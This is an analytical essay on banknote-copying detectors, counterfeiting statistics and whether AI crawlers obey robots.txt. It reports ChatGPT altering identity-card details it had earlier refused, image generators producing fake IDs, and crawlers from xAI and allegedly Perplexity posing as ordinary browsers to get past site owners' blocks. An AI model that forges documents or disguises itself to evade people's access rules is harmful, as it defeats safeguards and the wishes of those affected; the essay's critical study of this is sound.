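Evidence on later scanners and printers is thin. In *Recognition of Secret Banknote Patterns* (2010), Nieves, Ruiz-Agundez and Bringas noted that some hardware and software lacked the feature, but they expected most to include it in the foreseeable future. For binfalse's *Create an Unscanable Letter* (2016), a blogger added the circles to a letter and asked friends to scan it. The post reports that some scanners and printers ignored the circles, but it doesn't list the models or how many did so.

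*Anti-Counterfeiting for Polymer Banknotes Based on Polymer Substrate Fingerprinting* (2021) mentions in passing that flatbed scanners have a built-in function that searches for patterns such as the EURion constellation, but it does not measure how many scanners have it. The blogger's letter tests only for the circles, so a scanner with the CDS alone might copy the letter and still refuse a banknote.

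Photoshop still checks for banknotes. Adobe's *Photoshop and CDS* states that the check prevents customers from opening "detailed images of banknotes", which suggests that rough or small pictures may pass. In December 2025 Ripps objected that opening a picture that includes money is not illegal. Users made a similar complaint in 2004. Digimarc's agreement with the central banks runs to the end of 2029, according to the encyclopaedia article *Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group*. But the detailed public tests date from 2004, and Digimarc may have changed the detector considerably since then.

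Someone using Photoshop to copy a note starts with a scan, which carries over the watermark from the original artwork. An AI image generator can draw a banknote from a written request. The result may look like money to a person but lack the fine detail that a watermark detector needs. To block it, the developer would need a system that recognises what the picture shows, or one that rejects the request before drawing anything.

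Such tools do produce pictures of money. *AI Money Pictures Generator*, from one image service, advertises "hundred-dollar-style banknotes" for finance campaigns. *AI-generated image of stacks of $100 bills hidden in a bed drawer* (2026), from AI or Not, a company that sells software for detecting AI-made images, gives a 77% likelihood that the picture came from AI and lists ChatGPT as the most likely source, at 73%. These are a classifier's estimates, and the picture would be of little use to a counterfeiter. Neither example shows whether a generator would produce a flat, accurate, full-size image of a note, which is what matters for forgery.

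Researchers have tested AI tools more directly on identity documents. AI or Not's *AI Generates Fake IDs* (2026) reports that 16 commercial image generators produced some kind of identity document in 69 of 75 attempts. Biometric Update's *16 major AI image models found vulnerable to synthetic ID generation* presents this as a 92% success rate. But AI or Not says only five of the models produced something that looked like a genuine government document, so the 92% figure mostly measures how often the models attempted the request. AI or Not also has a commercial interest in making fakes seem common. Even so, no model refused every request in both its consumer app and its developer interface.

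Abrar, writing for the research group Dismislab, found that ChatGPT's refusals could vary within a single conversation. It replaced the photograph on an identity card but refused to change the names. After a later request, it changed the card's number and some of the personal details it had previously refused to alter. The photocopier Clayton described only had to find five circles on a page, whereas ChatGPT had to decide whether each request was acceptable.

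## What counterfeiting statistics show

Tests can show which notes a detector blocks, but not whether fewer people forge money because of it. The best evidence on that comes from police and central bank counts of the fake notes they collect.

The fullest US figures come from *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation* (Judson, 2025), by an economist at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The paper uses two sets of records. One comes from the Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting and separates passed notes, which someone had already spent or exchanged, from seized notes, which agents found before they reached the public. Judson used only the passed notes, because only those cost somebody money. The other set comes from the Federal Reserve's cash offices, which check the notes that commercial banks send in and log how many look fake.

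| Fiscal year | Fakes passed in the US ($ million) | Suspected fake $100 notes per million processed |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | – | 56.7 |
| 2000 | 39.7 | 41.3 |
| 2004 | 43.4 | 21.1 |
| 2008 | 64.1 | 17.3 |
| 2012 | 80.6 | 12.3 |
| 2016 | 81.6 | 11.4 |
| 2020 | 99.6 | 8.4 |
| 2023 | 102.0 | 7.6 |

The value of fakes passed each year rose about two and a half times between 2000 and 2023. But the amount of genuine currency more than quadrupled, from about $540 billion in 2001 to $2.3 trillion in 2023, so fakes became rarer relative to real money.

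How much rarer counterfeits have become is less clear. If half of all dollars are abroad, as Judson assumes for simplicity, people in the US passed about $150 in counterfeits for every million genuine dollars there in 2005 and about $90 in 2023, a fall of 40%. The cash offices' counterfeit rate for $100 notes fell by 64% between 2004 and 2023.

Commercial banks may explain part of the gap, because they look for fakes before sending notes to the Federal Reserve, which sees only what they miss. The U.S. Treasury's *The Use and Counterfeiting of United States Currency Abroad, Part 3* (2006) reported that the Federal Reserve found about a fifth of the passed fakes that reached the Secret Service. According to Judson, the Secret Service now receives about thirty times as many as the Federal Reserve finds. If commercial banks have become better at catching fakes, the cash offices' rate would have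 fallen even if forgers had passed just as many notes.

Judson also estimated how much fake money is in circulation at any one time. For a lower bound, she applied the cash offices' rate of 7.6 in a million to all the $100 notes in the country. If 40% of $100 notes are abroad, Americans held about $1.12 trillion of them in 2023, which implies $8.5 million in fakes. Secret Service records lead to a similar figure. They show $102 million passed in a year, which also implies about $8.5 million in circulation if a fake lasts about a month before someone hands it in. For all notes, she estimated a total of about $15 million, or one dollar in 80,000, and at most one in 40,000.

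The Treasury's estimate for 2005 was one in 10,000. Some of the apparent improvement comes from a change in assumptions, because Judson is now more confident that fakes do not last long.

Her figures on quality are the most relevant to copying tools. High-quality fakes imitate some of a note's security features. Low-quality ones typically come from inkjet printers or copiers, and a cashier with a little training should spot them. Nearly 90% of fakes of $20 and below are low-quality. So two decades after the detector reached Photoshop, most fakes of the notes Americans use most probably still come from ordinary office and home equipment. The losses were small, about $14 million in 2023.

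Fakes are rare in Europe too. The European Central Bank's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026) reports 444,000 fakes for the year, or 14 for every million genuine notes, and describes most of them as easy to detect. This rate is not comparable with Judson's 7.6 because it divides a year's fakes by all the genuine notes in circulation, while the Federal Reserve counts fakes among notes that commercial banks have already screened.

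### Who forges banknotes

Forgers once needed a printing press and the skill to run it, but that changed quickly. The National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007) reports that fewer than 20% of the counterfeiting operations the Secret Service closed down in 1995 used digital equipment, compared with 93% in 2001.

In the Treasury's figures, which continue the series, digital operations made up 453 of 469 in 2004 and 598 of 611 in 2005. The number of digital operations rose by about a third in a year when new copies of Photoshop already blocked images of banknotes. But the count depends on how hard the police look, and it gives small and large operations equal weight.

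By value, the fakes were split more evenly between digital equipment and offset presses, the ordinary machines of commercial printing. People passed $56.2 million in fake notes in the US in 2005. Inkjet printers produced $29.2 million of this, and machines that use toner, such as colour copiers and laser printers, produced $2.2 million. Nearly all the rest came from offset presses, most of them abroad.

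The committee sorted counterfeiters into five classes by their tools and skill. Primitive counterfeiters alter real notes by hand, for example by pasting new numbers on a $10 note to make it look like a $100 note. They use no digital tools, so banknote detection cannot stop them.

A built-in limit is most likely to stop opportunists. Their median age is perhaps 18, and they print a few notes at a time, mostly $20s, which they or their friends spend in shops. They got their scanner and printer for other reasons and have invested nothing in forgery, so an error message may make them give up.

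Petty criminals use the same equipment but intend to counterfeit repeatedly. They buy better paper and inks, and share tricks online, including ways to beat the pens that shops use to test paper. They can probably find an image editor without the detector. Nextgov's *How Inkjet Printers Are Changing the Art of Counterfeit Money* (2014) describes a woman who soaked $5 notes in degreaser, scrubbed off the ink with a toothbrush and reprinted them as $50s and $100s on a Hewlett-Packard printer. She admitted making up to $20,000 over two years.

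Professional criminals print in bulk, mainly on offset presses, and sell through criminal networks. State-sponsored counterfeiters, such as those the US government suspects in North Korea, make their own paper and inks and print as a government does. A check in consumer software hardly affects either group, although a professional might use an image editor to prepare printing plates. The National Academies' *Emerging Counterfeiting Technology Threats* describes a hypothetical petty criminal who runs an offset workshop in a garage with a used press and a pirated copy of Photoshop. The latest Photoshop would have refused the scan, but an older pirated copy would not.

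Inkjet and toner fakes together made up 56% of the value of counterfeit notes passed in 2005. Better detection in home and office equipment could still have prevented roughly that share at most, and only if petty criminals had given up as readily as opportunists.

A National Research Council committee wrote that limits in printers and software "undoubtedly deter casual counterfeiting" but gave no figures. Its interim report, *Is That Real?* (2006), rated how well the Counterfeit Deterrence System and other features deterred each class of counterfeiter, but it based these ratings on reasoning about each class's tools, not on observing counterfeiters. The committee also expected opportunists to use imaging equipment more as it became cheaper and better, and they may well have done so. The Secret Service attributed nearly 60% of the $88.7 million in fakes recovered in the US in fiscal 2013,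 or about $53 million, to inkjet and laser printers. The equivalent figure for 2005 was $38 million, including seized notes.

Comparing inkjet printers with toner machines, such as colour copiers, gives more support to the idea that banknote detection works. Colour copiers had detectors in the 1990s, while people who scanned notes into a home computer were unlikely to encounter one before about 2003. In 2005, the passed counterfeits made on inkjet printers were worth more than 13 times as much as those made on toner machines. The copiers' detectors may have contributed to this difference, but inkjet printers were also cheap and could be used in private, whereas colour copiers were usually in offices or shops.

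### Making fakes and passing them

A built-in limit acts at only one point, when somebody makes a fake. The committee devised a simple model to compare security features that act at different points.

In the model, counterfeiters produce fakes at a rate ρ and try to spend them. A fraction s of these attempts succeed. Whoever accepts a fake tries to spend it again, θ times a year, and each time it has the same chance of being accepted. Otherwise, it drops out of circulation. Banks also remove fakes, at a rate β. Eventually as many fakes leave circulation as enter it. If the police confiscate a fixed share of what counterfeiters make, the amount in circulation is then proportional to

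(ρ × s) ÷ ((1 − s) × θ + β)

The committee set θ at 50, so a fake changes hands about once a week, and β at 10, so one reaches a Federal Reserve Bank after about five weeks. It then compared two hypothetical features. The first is easy to check but easy to imitate. It defeats 90% of attempts to pass a fake (ρ = 0.9) and deters 10% of production (s = 0.1). The second is hard to imitate but hard to check, so ρ is 0.1 and s is 0.9.

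In the National Research Council's worked example, a hard-to-imitate feature leaves almost four times as much fake money in circulation as an easy-to-check one, though a simple scorecard would rate them equally. The numerator of the formula is 0.09 for both, but the denominator is 15 for the hard-to-imitate feature and 55 for the easy-to-check one. When a note is easy to check, a fake that gets past one cashier will probably fail with the next, whereas a fake of a hard-to-check note can circulate for weeks. A feature that was moderately good at both did worst of all, and one that was very good at both left only about a tenth as many fakes as the easy-to-check feature.

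A banknote detector in a copying tool resembles the hard-to-imitate feature because it reduces production but doesn't help cashiers spot fakes. If half of all attempts to pass a fake succeed, halving production would halve the number of fakes in circulation, while halving the success rate would cut it by 63%. The second cut is larger because fewer fakes would enter circulation and those that did would leave sooner.

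The result depends on how one measures the harm, however. A fake costs the public its face value only once, no matter how many times it changes hands, because the last holder bears the loss. The yearly loss in the model therefore depends on ρ × s, which is the same for both imaginary features, so preventing production reduces the public's loss as much as preventing passing does. The hard-to-imitate feature does worse only if the number of fakes in circulation matters for its own sake, perhaps because it weakens confidence in the currency.

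The committee warned against using the model to make policy. It had chosen the model's numbers for illustration and suggested that the government run experiments to measure the real values. The model also assumes that the classes of counterfeiter do not affect one another, so an opportunist who can't copy a note never buys fakes from a professional.

### Canada's rise and fall

Canada's counterfeiting problem was much worse than that of the US, so a large effect should be easier to see in its figures. According to the Bank of Canada's *Information with respect to the prevalence of counterfeiting*, people passed 21,200 fakes in 1992. The Bank blamed the later increase on the computer revolution, and said that inkjet printers and colour copiers produced most fakes. The Bank of Canada's *Annual Report 2006* (2007) puts the number passed at 552,700 in 2004, 402,568 in 2005 and 287,088 in 2006.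 Figures published at the time by the Royal Canadian Mounted Police show the same fall as a rate, from 470 fakes per million genuine notes in 2004 to 133 in July 2007. The rate was 35 by 2010, according to the Bank of Canada's *Information on the prevalence of counterfeiting in Canada* (2020), and 7 in 2021, according to Blue Line's *Counterfeit currency*.

The worst of these years was 2004, when Photoshop already recognised some Canadian notes in Bradner's tests. So the detector did not prevent the surge, but it may still have had an effect. People replace software and scanners slowly, and a detector that reached them over several years might have produced the gradual fall that followed.

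The Bank gave other explanations, including the notes it had issued from 2004 with a holographic stripe, a watermark portrait and a colour-shifting thread. By the end of 2006, these and other notes of the same series made up about 87% of those in active circulation. The Bank also credited the police with breaking up several operations, the courts with taking the crime more seriously, and retailers with checking notes more often. Its annual report mentions the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group only in a separate passage on international cooperation. The Bank belonged to the group and would have had good reason to credit the detector if it had evidence that the detector worked, although its secrecy about the system might have kept it from doing so.

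New designs protected Canadian notes only temporarily. In 2008, forgers passed more than 63,700 copies of the new $100 note with the metallic stripe, mostly in Toronto and Montréal, according to the Bank of Canada (2021). The Bank then switched from paper to polymer, a plastic that is harder to imitate with a home printer. Central Banking's *Counterfeiting rate 'extremely low' for Canadian polymer notes* reported 0.56 fakes per million polymer notes when they made up 75% of notes in circulation.

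Forgers could use the same software and printers on either material, so comparing paper and polymer notes gives better evidence of the effect of design than the national total does. Polymer's advantage has since shrunk. According to the Bank of Canada, passed fakes of the first polymer series rose from about 6,500 in 2016 to 28,300 in 2019, and their share of all fakes rose from 37% to 84%.

More recently, Canadian forgers have returned to offset printing. The RCMP's *Statistics pertaining to counterfeit Canadian currency* (2026), which includes both passed and seized notes, shows that offset fakes rose from 201 in 2014 to 111,077 in 2025, while toner fakes fell from 32,008 to 3,109. The 2025 figures are provisional. The increase in offset fakes partly reflects large seizures, and one raid can change a year's total. Detectors in copiers would not prevent offset printing, and inkjet printers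 still produced 66,576 of the 2025 fakes.

The euro's counterfeiting rate fell later than Canada's. The National Research Council's interim report gives a 2005 estimate of 65 fakes per million genuine notes. The rate was still 64 in 2009 and had dropped to 17 by 2020, according to an AFP report in Courthouse News. Agence Europe's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes detected remains very low* (2024) gives 12 for 2021 and 16 for 2023. Photoshop recognised some euro notes from the start of 2004, so if detection caused the decline, the effect took at least five years to show. A new series of euro notes began to appear in 2013.

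### What caused the decline

The fall in fake $100 notes in the US is the sharpest in Judson's figures, but it is weak evidence about the effect of detection in software. The rate fell by 63% in the eight years to 2004, when the check in Photoshop was less than a year old, and then took 19 years to fall by a similar proportion. A redesigned $100 note came out in 1996, at the start of those eight years. Professionals also made most fake $100s, and early testers disagreed about whether Photoshop recognised the note.

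The $20 note is a better test, because opportunists copy it most. Judson estimated from the cash offices' records that fake $20s in circulation totalled $0.6 million in both 2000 and 2004, $0.4 million in 2008 and $0.3 million in 2023. The timing fits the detector, but the totals can't separate its effect from that of the new $20 note's better security features. The government issued the new note in October 2003, a month before Photoshop CS came out, and Bradner's copy of Photoshop recognised only the new design.

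Public education and policing also changed. After a campaign for the new $20, 85% of Americans recognised its features. Seizures of fake dollars abroad fell from $350 million in 1995 to $20 million in 2005. The National Research Council's committee attributed the fall to diplomacy and the closure of large counterfeiting operations, particularly in Colombia. Judson partly credits more secure notes and public education, but says nobody can be certain how much each factor contributed. There is also no obvious comparison group, because Adobe and its rivals sold the same software around the world.

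Fakes became rarer relative to genuine money even as scanners and printers became better and cheaper. Detection may have helped to hold forgers back, but better notes and better-trained cashiers could have had the same effect. Detection should more specifically reduce the share of fakes that people make with scanners and printers. In the US, that share rose from less than 1% in 1995 to 54% in 2005, and was nearly 60% in 2013. It might have risen further without detection, particularly since the police were closing down offset operations over part of this period. But these figures give no sign of a large effect.

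The Secret Service has some of the data needed for a better test, because it classifies fakes by how they were made. Researchers could compare digital fakes of the old and new $20 notes before and after late 2003, since the old notes remained legal tender and forgers could choose either. A similar comparison for offset fakes would show how much the new design deterred forgers whom the detector did not affect, and any extra fall in digital fakes might be due to detection. However, the new security features probably gave an amateur with an inkjet printer more trouble than a professional with a press, which could also explain an extra fall.

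A central bank could avoid this problem by printing two batches of a note, identical except for a watermark on one of them. A scanned fake normally carries the original's serial number, so investigators could count the copies of each batch. If the detector works, they should find fewer copies of the watermarked notes. Forgers who alter serial numbers would make the count unreliable. Others might scan another note when the first one failed, which would make the detector look more effective than it is.

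Police could check seized computers to find out which image editor and version each forger had used. If most had an old copy of Photoshop or another program without the detector, that would suggest the detector had led some of them to switch tools. But people who gave up leave no fakes or computers for the police to examine. To estimate how many people give up, a central bank could ask volunteers to copy a note under supervision on ordinary home equipment, with the detector switched on for only half of them, and record how many in each half had a usable image by the end of the day.

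## Whether AI crawlers obey user-agent rules

Website owners can observe the effects of their restrictions better than central banks can, because a web server normally logs every request with the page, the time, the sender's network address and the user agent. A researcher can post a rule and then check the log to see which crawlers broke it. The main weakness of this evidence is that crawlers can send a false user agent.

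### A request and two ways to refuse it

Suppose a writer has put an essay online and does not want OpenAI to train models on it. OpenAI collects training data with a crawler named GPTBot, so the writer adds two lines to the site's robots.txt file:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The slash covers every page on the site. Stripped of technical details, GPTBot's request for the essay would look like this:

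```
GET /essay.html
User-Agent: GPTBot
```

If GPTBot obeys robots.txt, it fetches that file first, finds the rule under its name and never requests the essay, so the log shows only the request for robots.txt. If GPTBot ignores the file, it requests the essay and receives it, because the server does not enforce robots.txt itself. The writer can still find the breach in the log under GPTBot's name. But the operator could also replace "GPTBot" with the name of an ordinary browser such as Chrome. The server would again send the essay, and the log would appear to show a human reader.

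To enforce a robots.txt rule against GPTBot, a site owner has to make the server refuse the crawler by name, usually with the error "403 Forbidden". This works even if GPTBot ignores robots.txt, but not if it identifies itself as Chrome. To detect a disguised crawler, the server needs other clues, such as a network address that belongs to a data centre or behaviour unlike a real browser's. Many owners leave this to a company such as Cloudflare, whose network stands between visitors and more than 20% of web domains, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on online advertising. Other crawlers can also call themselves GPTBot, but owners can check them against the network addresses that OpenAI publishes for its crawlers.

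### Training, search and users' questions

AI companies run three kinds of crawlers. Training crawlers, such as GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot, collect pages in bulk. Search crawlers, such as OpenAI's OAI-SearchBot, build an index that a chatbot searches later. Fetchers, such as ChatGPT-User and Anthropic's Claude-User, load a page when somebody asks a question that needs it.

Because OpenAI's crawlers have separate names, a site can refuse GPTBot and still appear in ChatGPT's search answers if it admits OAI-SearchBot. Google makes this harder because Googlebot gathers pages for both its search engine and AI training. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) explains that an owner who blocks Googlebot at the server may vanish from Google's search results. Google's alternative is Google-Extended, a name that no crawler uses. An owner who disallows it in robots.txt tells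 Google not to train on the pages that Googlebot collects. No server can enforce that choice, because Googlebot's requests look the same whether or not Google will train on the pages.

*AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) describes Cloudflare's Content-Signal line, which site owners add to robots.txt to state separate preferences for search, AI training and use in AI answers. In September 2026 Cloudflare also began to enforce some of these distinctions. For domains new to its network, it blocks training crawlers and users' fetchers by default on pages with advertisements, but allows search crawlers. If a customer chooses to block training, Cloudflare now blocks Googlebot too.

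The large American AI companies mostly say that their training and search crawlers obey robots.txt, but they disagree about fetchers, which visit pages at a user's request. On 9 December 2025, OpenAI removed its promise that ChatGPT-User would comply. It now states in its documentation that, because a person starts these visits, "robots.txt rules may not apply". Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, takes the same position on Perplexity-User, and Google has stated in its documentation since March 2026 that its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file. Anthropic confirmed in February 2026 that all three of its bots obey robots.txt, including Claude-User.

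OpenAI's argument has some merit. The person asking could have opened the page in a browser, and browsers do not consult robots.txt. The current standard defines crawlers as automated clients and does not mention visits that a person triggers. But the person usually sees an answer written by software instead of the page, so the site loses that person's visit.

A service may also use its copy of a page to answer other people. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, asked ChatGPT and Claude about a page on a site they controlled, then asked a different question about the same page from another person's account. In all three trials, both services answered the second person from the copy they had fetched for the first, without returning to the site. The comparison with a browser therefore fits only the first person who asks. Anthropic reuses pages this way, but its fetcher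 still checks robots.txt, so reusing pages does not prevent a company from obeying it.

### Who uses the rules

Large websites reacted soon after OpenAI announced the names of its crawlers in August 2023. Liu and colleagues, most of them at the University of California San Diego, examined two years of robots.txt files from 40,455 consistently popular sites. By October 2024, 12–14% of the most popular sites and 8–10% of the others had completely disallowed at least one AI crawler by name. Zyte, a company that sells web-scraping tools, gives a more recent figure of 12.7% in its *State of Web Access 2026* (2026).

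Zyte reports that a further 27.2% of sites block every bot with an asterisk rule. Liu and colleagues found such a rule on fewer than 2% of their sites. The samples differ, but that would be a very large change in two years, and Zyte may have counted sites that block bots from only some of their pages.

Counts of robots.txt files also miss sites that refuse crawlers at the server. Liu and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular sites as an ordinary Chrome browser, then again under two of Anthropic's crawler names. Of these sites, 1,433, or 14%, responded differently to the Anthropic names, usually with an error. Only 35 of the 1,433 also named the two crawlers in robots.txt. The true share of sites that block is probably higher, because the test could not detect blocking by network address and 15% of the sites turned away the researchers' automated browser whatever name it used.

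Individuals have much less control. The same group surveyed 203 artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After reading an explanation, 75% of those artists said they would probably use it, although 77% doubted that AI companies would respect it. The researchers recruited through artists' professional networks, which may have attracted people already worried about AI.

Liu and colleagues found 1,182 artists' websites in the directories of two American artists' associations, and more than three quarters were on one of eight hosting services. Only one service, the paid version of Wix, let customers edit robots.txt directly, and none of its customers in the sample had done so. Squarespace offered a single button that disallowed ten AI crawlers, but only 17% of its 293 artists had switched it on. The company promised in the button's description that a customer's site "won't be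 scanned to train AI models", which a change to robots.txt cannot guarantee.

### Tests on researchers' own sites

Liu and colleagues also tested whether crawlers obeyed. They set up two websites and linked to them from other pages. One site's robots.txt file used an asterisk rule to disallow every crawler, and the other's disallowed AI crawlers by name. Between September 2024 and March 2025, nine AI crawlers visited without being prompted. Seven obeyed, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Common Crawl's CCBot. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file but took the pages. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading the file. Another 12 AI crawlers on the study's list never visited, so the test could not show whether they obey.

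Fetchers load a page only when a user asks for it, so they need a different test. In November 2024 the researchers told ChatGPT and Meta's assistant to open the two sites, and both read robots.txt and stopped. The researchers then tested apps that outside developers offer in ChatGPT's store, many of which use their own crawlers to fetch pages. Of the 23 crawlers they identified through these apps, 20 never requested robots.txt, and only one read it and obeyed.

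The artists' distrust was therefore misplaced for most of the large companies' training crawlers, at least in that period, but about right for the apps.

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) found much lower compliance when it tested four versions of robots.txt on one website for two weeks each. On a scale from 0 to 1, average compliance was 0.618 when the file told bots to wait between requests, 0.314 when it limited them to one folder, and 0.261 when it disallowed everything. That order makes commercial sense, because a bot that waits between requests can still collect the pages that a complete ban would deny it.

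However, these averages include many bots unconnected to AI. GPTBot, ClaudeBot and ChatGPT-User each scored a perfect 1.0 under the complete ban, which agrees with the San Diego results. The versions also ran one after another, so some of the fall could come from different bots visiting in different fortnights. Some bots used false names, and an impostor calling itself GPTBot would lower GPTBot's score.

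Chen and colleagues at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology made the most recent independent measurements, between September and November 2026. They asked AI services questions about pages on two sites of their own, mainly through developer APIs. Claude-User had requested robots.txt within the previous hour for 99.9% of the pages it fetched. It kept its copy of the rules for a little over an hour, so a new rule could take that long to take effect. ChatGPT-User never requested the file.

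Both test sites allowed every crawler, so the study did not record any violations. But a fetcher that never requests robots.txt can hardly follow it unless it uses a copy that another of the company's crawlers collected. OpenAI's stated policy makes such sharing unlikely.

ChatGPT-User obeyed robots.txt when the San Diego and Duke researchers tested it, but OpenAI withdrew its promise at the end of 2025, and by autumn 2026 the fetcher was not requesting the file. Site owners who had relied on the promise lost their protection through no fault of their own. The change affects a growing part of the traffic, as visits triggered by questions to AI assistants grew more than 15-fold during 2025, according to Cloudflare figures cited by Chen and colleagues. Training crawlers, which did better in these tests, still account for 67.5% of AI-driven traffic, according to figures from the security company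 HUMAN reported by Fortune (2026), but their share is shrinking.

### TollBit's counts on publishers' sites

Researchers' test sites are small and new, and crawlers may treat an established newspaper differently. The largest published counts from working sites come from TollBit, which monitors bots for publishers and sells them a system for charging AI companies. TollBit gains customers if publishers believe that crawlers ignore robots.txt. It also counts any request for a disallowed page as a bypass, even if the crawler's operator has never promised to obey robots.txt.

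In TollBit's *State of the AI Bots*, 13.26% of AI bots' requests in the second quarter of 2025 bypassed robots.txt, up from 3.3% at the end of 2024. Digiday reported that the figure reached 30% in the last quarter of 2025, and 42% for ChatGPT-User. Most of that quarter came before OpenAI changed its documentation, so either ChatGPT-User's behaviour changed first or TollBit's publishers saw behaviour that had not appeared in the controlled tests.

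Site owners may have caused part of this rapid rise in apparent disobedience by forbidding more bots. The bypass rate is the share of AI bot requests that go to forbidden pages. If a bot never reads robots.txt and visits every site equally often, its bypass rate equals the share of sites that forbid it. When that share rises from 3% to 30%, so does the bypass rate, although the bot has not changed. Among TollBit's publishers, the number of sites that blocked or redirected AI bots rose by 336% in the year to mid-2025.

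In the first half of 2026, about 15% of the fetchers TollBit could identify in Europe reached pages that European sites had disallowed, according to PPC Land. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier 30%, which covered requests from every kind of AI bot. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and You.com's YouBot each reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites whose rules named them.

A fetcher visits a site only when someone's question leads there, so even one that ignored every rule would leave no trace on many sites. The figure of "nearly half of sites" therefore does not show that these three obeyed the rules on the rest. Low counts are just as hard to interpret, because a bot cannot break a rule that a site has not set. Only 9% of European sites disallow Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America.

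TollBit also found that the median European site's rules were ignored nearly three times as often as the median North American site's. The data came from 3,906 publishers, 456 of them European, according to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*. A researcher at the news-media association INMA told Digiday that TollBit's mix of customers could explain some of the regional differences. Cloudflare and the security company DataDome did not see this gap in their own traffic, but their figures measure how many bots visit, not how many obey the rules.

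### Crawlers under other names

All of these counts except those of Chen and colleagues depend on bots identifying themselves. Chen and colleagues added a different tag to the web address in each question they asked. Nobody else knew that address, so any request for it had to come from the service they had asked, whatever name its bot used.

This exposed the fetcher of xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot. It identified itself as Safari or Chrome on a Mac. It typically sent six requests for each question, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers sent one. Its 8,286 requests came from 7,774 IP addresses on about 1,260 networks. The researchers checked 100 of the requests by hand and traced 62 to internet and telephone providers, which connect households. A site owner who blocked these addresses would probably also block human readers.

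The researchers could not tell whether xAI's fetcher had read robots.txt, because requests for that file contain no tag. Their description of xAI as not honouring the file therefore goes slightly beyond their evidence. Either way, site owners have no name to use in a rule for this fetcher, and xAI's documentation does not give one.

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of deliberately hiding its crawlers. Some Cloudflare customers had complained that Perplexity was still getting their pages even though they had disallowed its two declared crawlers in robots.txt and blocked them at the server. Cloudflare then set up new, unpublicised websites that disallowed all bots, and Perplexity still described their contents when asked. Cloudflare reported that when a site blocked the declared crawlers, Perplexity used others with the user agent of an ordinary Chrome browser. Cloudflare removed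 Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the disguised traffic.

Perplexity denied the accusation. It said that Cloudflare had mistaken requests from BrowserBase, an outside company's automated browser service, for Perplexity's. It also said that an assistant fetching a page for a user is not a crawler.

Cloudflare sells protection against bots, so it had a commercial interest in the dispute. But its test is harder to dismiss than its customers' complaints, because Perplexity could not have held old copies of pages on brand-new sites. Perplexity's second argument is a reason to ignore robots.txt, but it does not explain why a fetcher would identify itself as a browser after a server had refused it. The dispute over BrowserBase is about who sent the requests, which outsiders cannot determine from user agents alone.

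The volume of disguised traffic may be very large. TollBit's *State of the Bots* estimated that at the end of 2024 the average site received almost as many requests from unidentified scrapers as from identified AI bots, though TollBit cannot tell how many of the unidentified ones work for AI companies. New York University's Engelberg Center surveyed libraries, museums and other institutions with online collections. Respondents reported that some bots hid where they came from, and the center concluded that robots.txt did not stop bots from overwhelming collections.

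Cloudflare and others have proposed that crawlers sign their requests cryptographically, so that a server can verify who sent them. This would stop an impostor from using GPTBot's name. But a crawler posing as a human reader would not sign its requests. Even if a site owner refused all unsigned automated requests, they would still have to tell the disguised crawler from a person.

### Copies that reach AI companies another way

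OpenAI may have a site's pages even if the site's logs show no visits from GPTBot. The company announced the crawler's name about nine months after it released ChatGPT, and site owners who added a rule against it that day could not take back pages that crawlers had already copied.

Companies can also get a site's pages from third parties. Many train models on Common Crawl's archive, so pages can still end up in training data if their owner disallows GPTBot but not CCBot. Other firms scrape pages for paying customers, and TollBit (2026) notes that many of them do not obey robots.txt unless a customer changes the settings. An owner's robots.txt rules also apply only to the owner's site. Several artists told Liu and colleagues that they posted work on multiple platforms and could change the rules only on their own sites.

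Chen and colleagues changed test pages after AI services had read them and found that ChatGPT's underlying service could give outdated answers for about 30 minutes, and Anthropic's and xAI's services for a day or more. A site owner who blocks a fetcher may therefore still see answers based on the blocked page hours later.

These other routes weaken some of the evidence for secret crawling. TollBit observed that Perplexity kept sending visitors to sites that had blocked it, and inferred that Perplexity was still scraping them. But a link can come from a search index, an old copy or another site that mentions the article. OpenAI says a site can refuse OAI-SearchBot and still appear in ChatGPT as a plain link.

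### What blocking costs a site

Website owners who block AI crawlers may lose human visitors, because chatbots sometimes name or link to their sources. Zhao and Berman (2025) tried to measure this loss in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, which covers 30 newspaper websites, 24 of which disallowed AI crawlers in robots.txt at some point. They compared the change in each newspaper's traffic after it blocked crawlers with the change over the same weeks at newspapers that never blocked them or had not yet done so. This removes the effect of events that affected all the newspapers, such as a slow news month.

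In the six weeks after blocking, weekly visits were about 7% lower than they would otherwise have been. Three sources of traffic data gave similar estimates. One of them, from the research company Comscore, tracks the browsing of a panel of American households, so the fall is unlikely to be only lost bot traffic. But the Comscore estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from a 14% fall to a 2% rise. For the main source, the range is from a fall of under 1% to a fall of 13%.

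Zhao and Berman found no sign that newspapers had blocked crawlers because their traffic was already falling. When they assigned false blocking dates at random, they found no similar fall in traffic. After about 20 weeks, however, the estimated effect of blocking was still negative but no longer statistically significant. Among the 500 largest news sites, they found no fall for those ranked below 100.

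The timing does not fit very well with Zhao and Berman's suggestion that chatbots mentioned the newspapers less often, so fewer people thought to visit them. Most of the blocking took place in the second half of 2023, when few people reached news sites through chatbots. Blocking a training crawler also cannot remove a newspaper from a model that has already been trained, so any effect should take much longer than six weeks to appear. Rules against ChatGPT-User could have worked faster, but they would have affected only a small amount of traffic. The 7% is the best available estimate of the short-term loss to a large newspaper, but it needs confirmation from a later period because the study's main analysis ends before May 2024, when Google began placing AI-written summaries above its search results.

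Liu and colleagues counted 484 popular sites that dropped their restrictions on GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024. Many belonged to publishers such as Condé Nast and Dotdash Meredith, which had signed agreements to license their articles to OpenAI.

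## Experiments on what AI models reproduce and what filters stop

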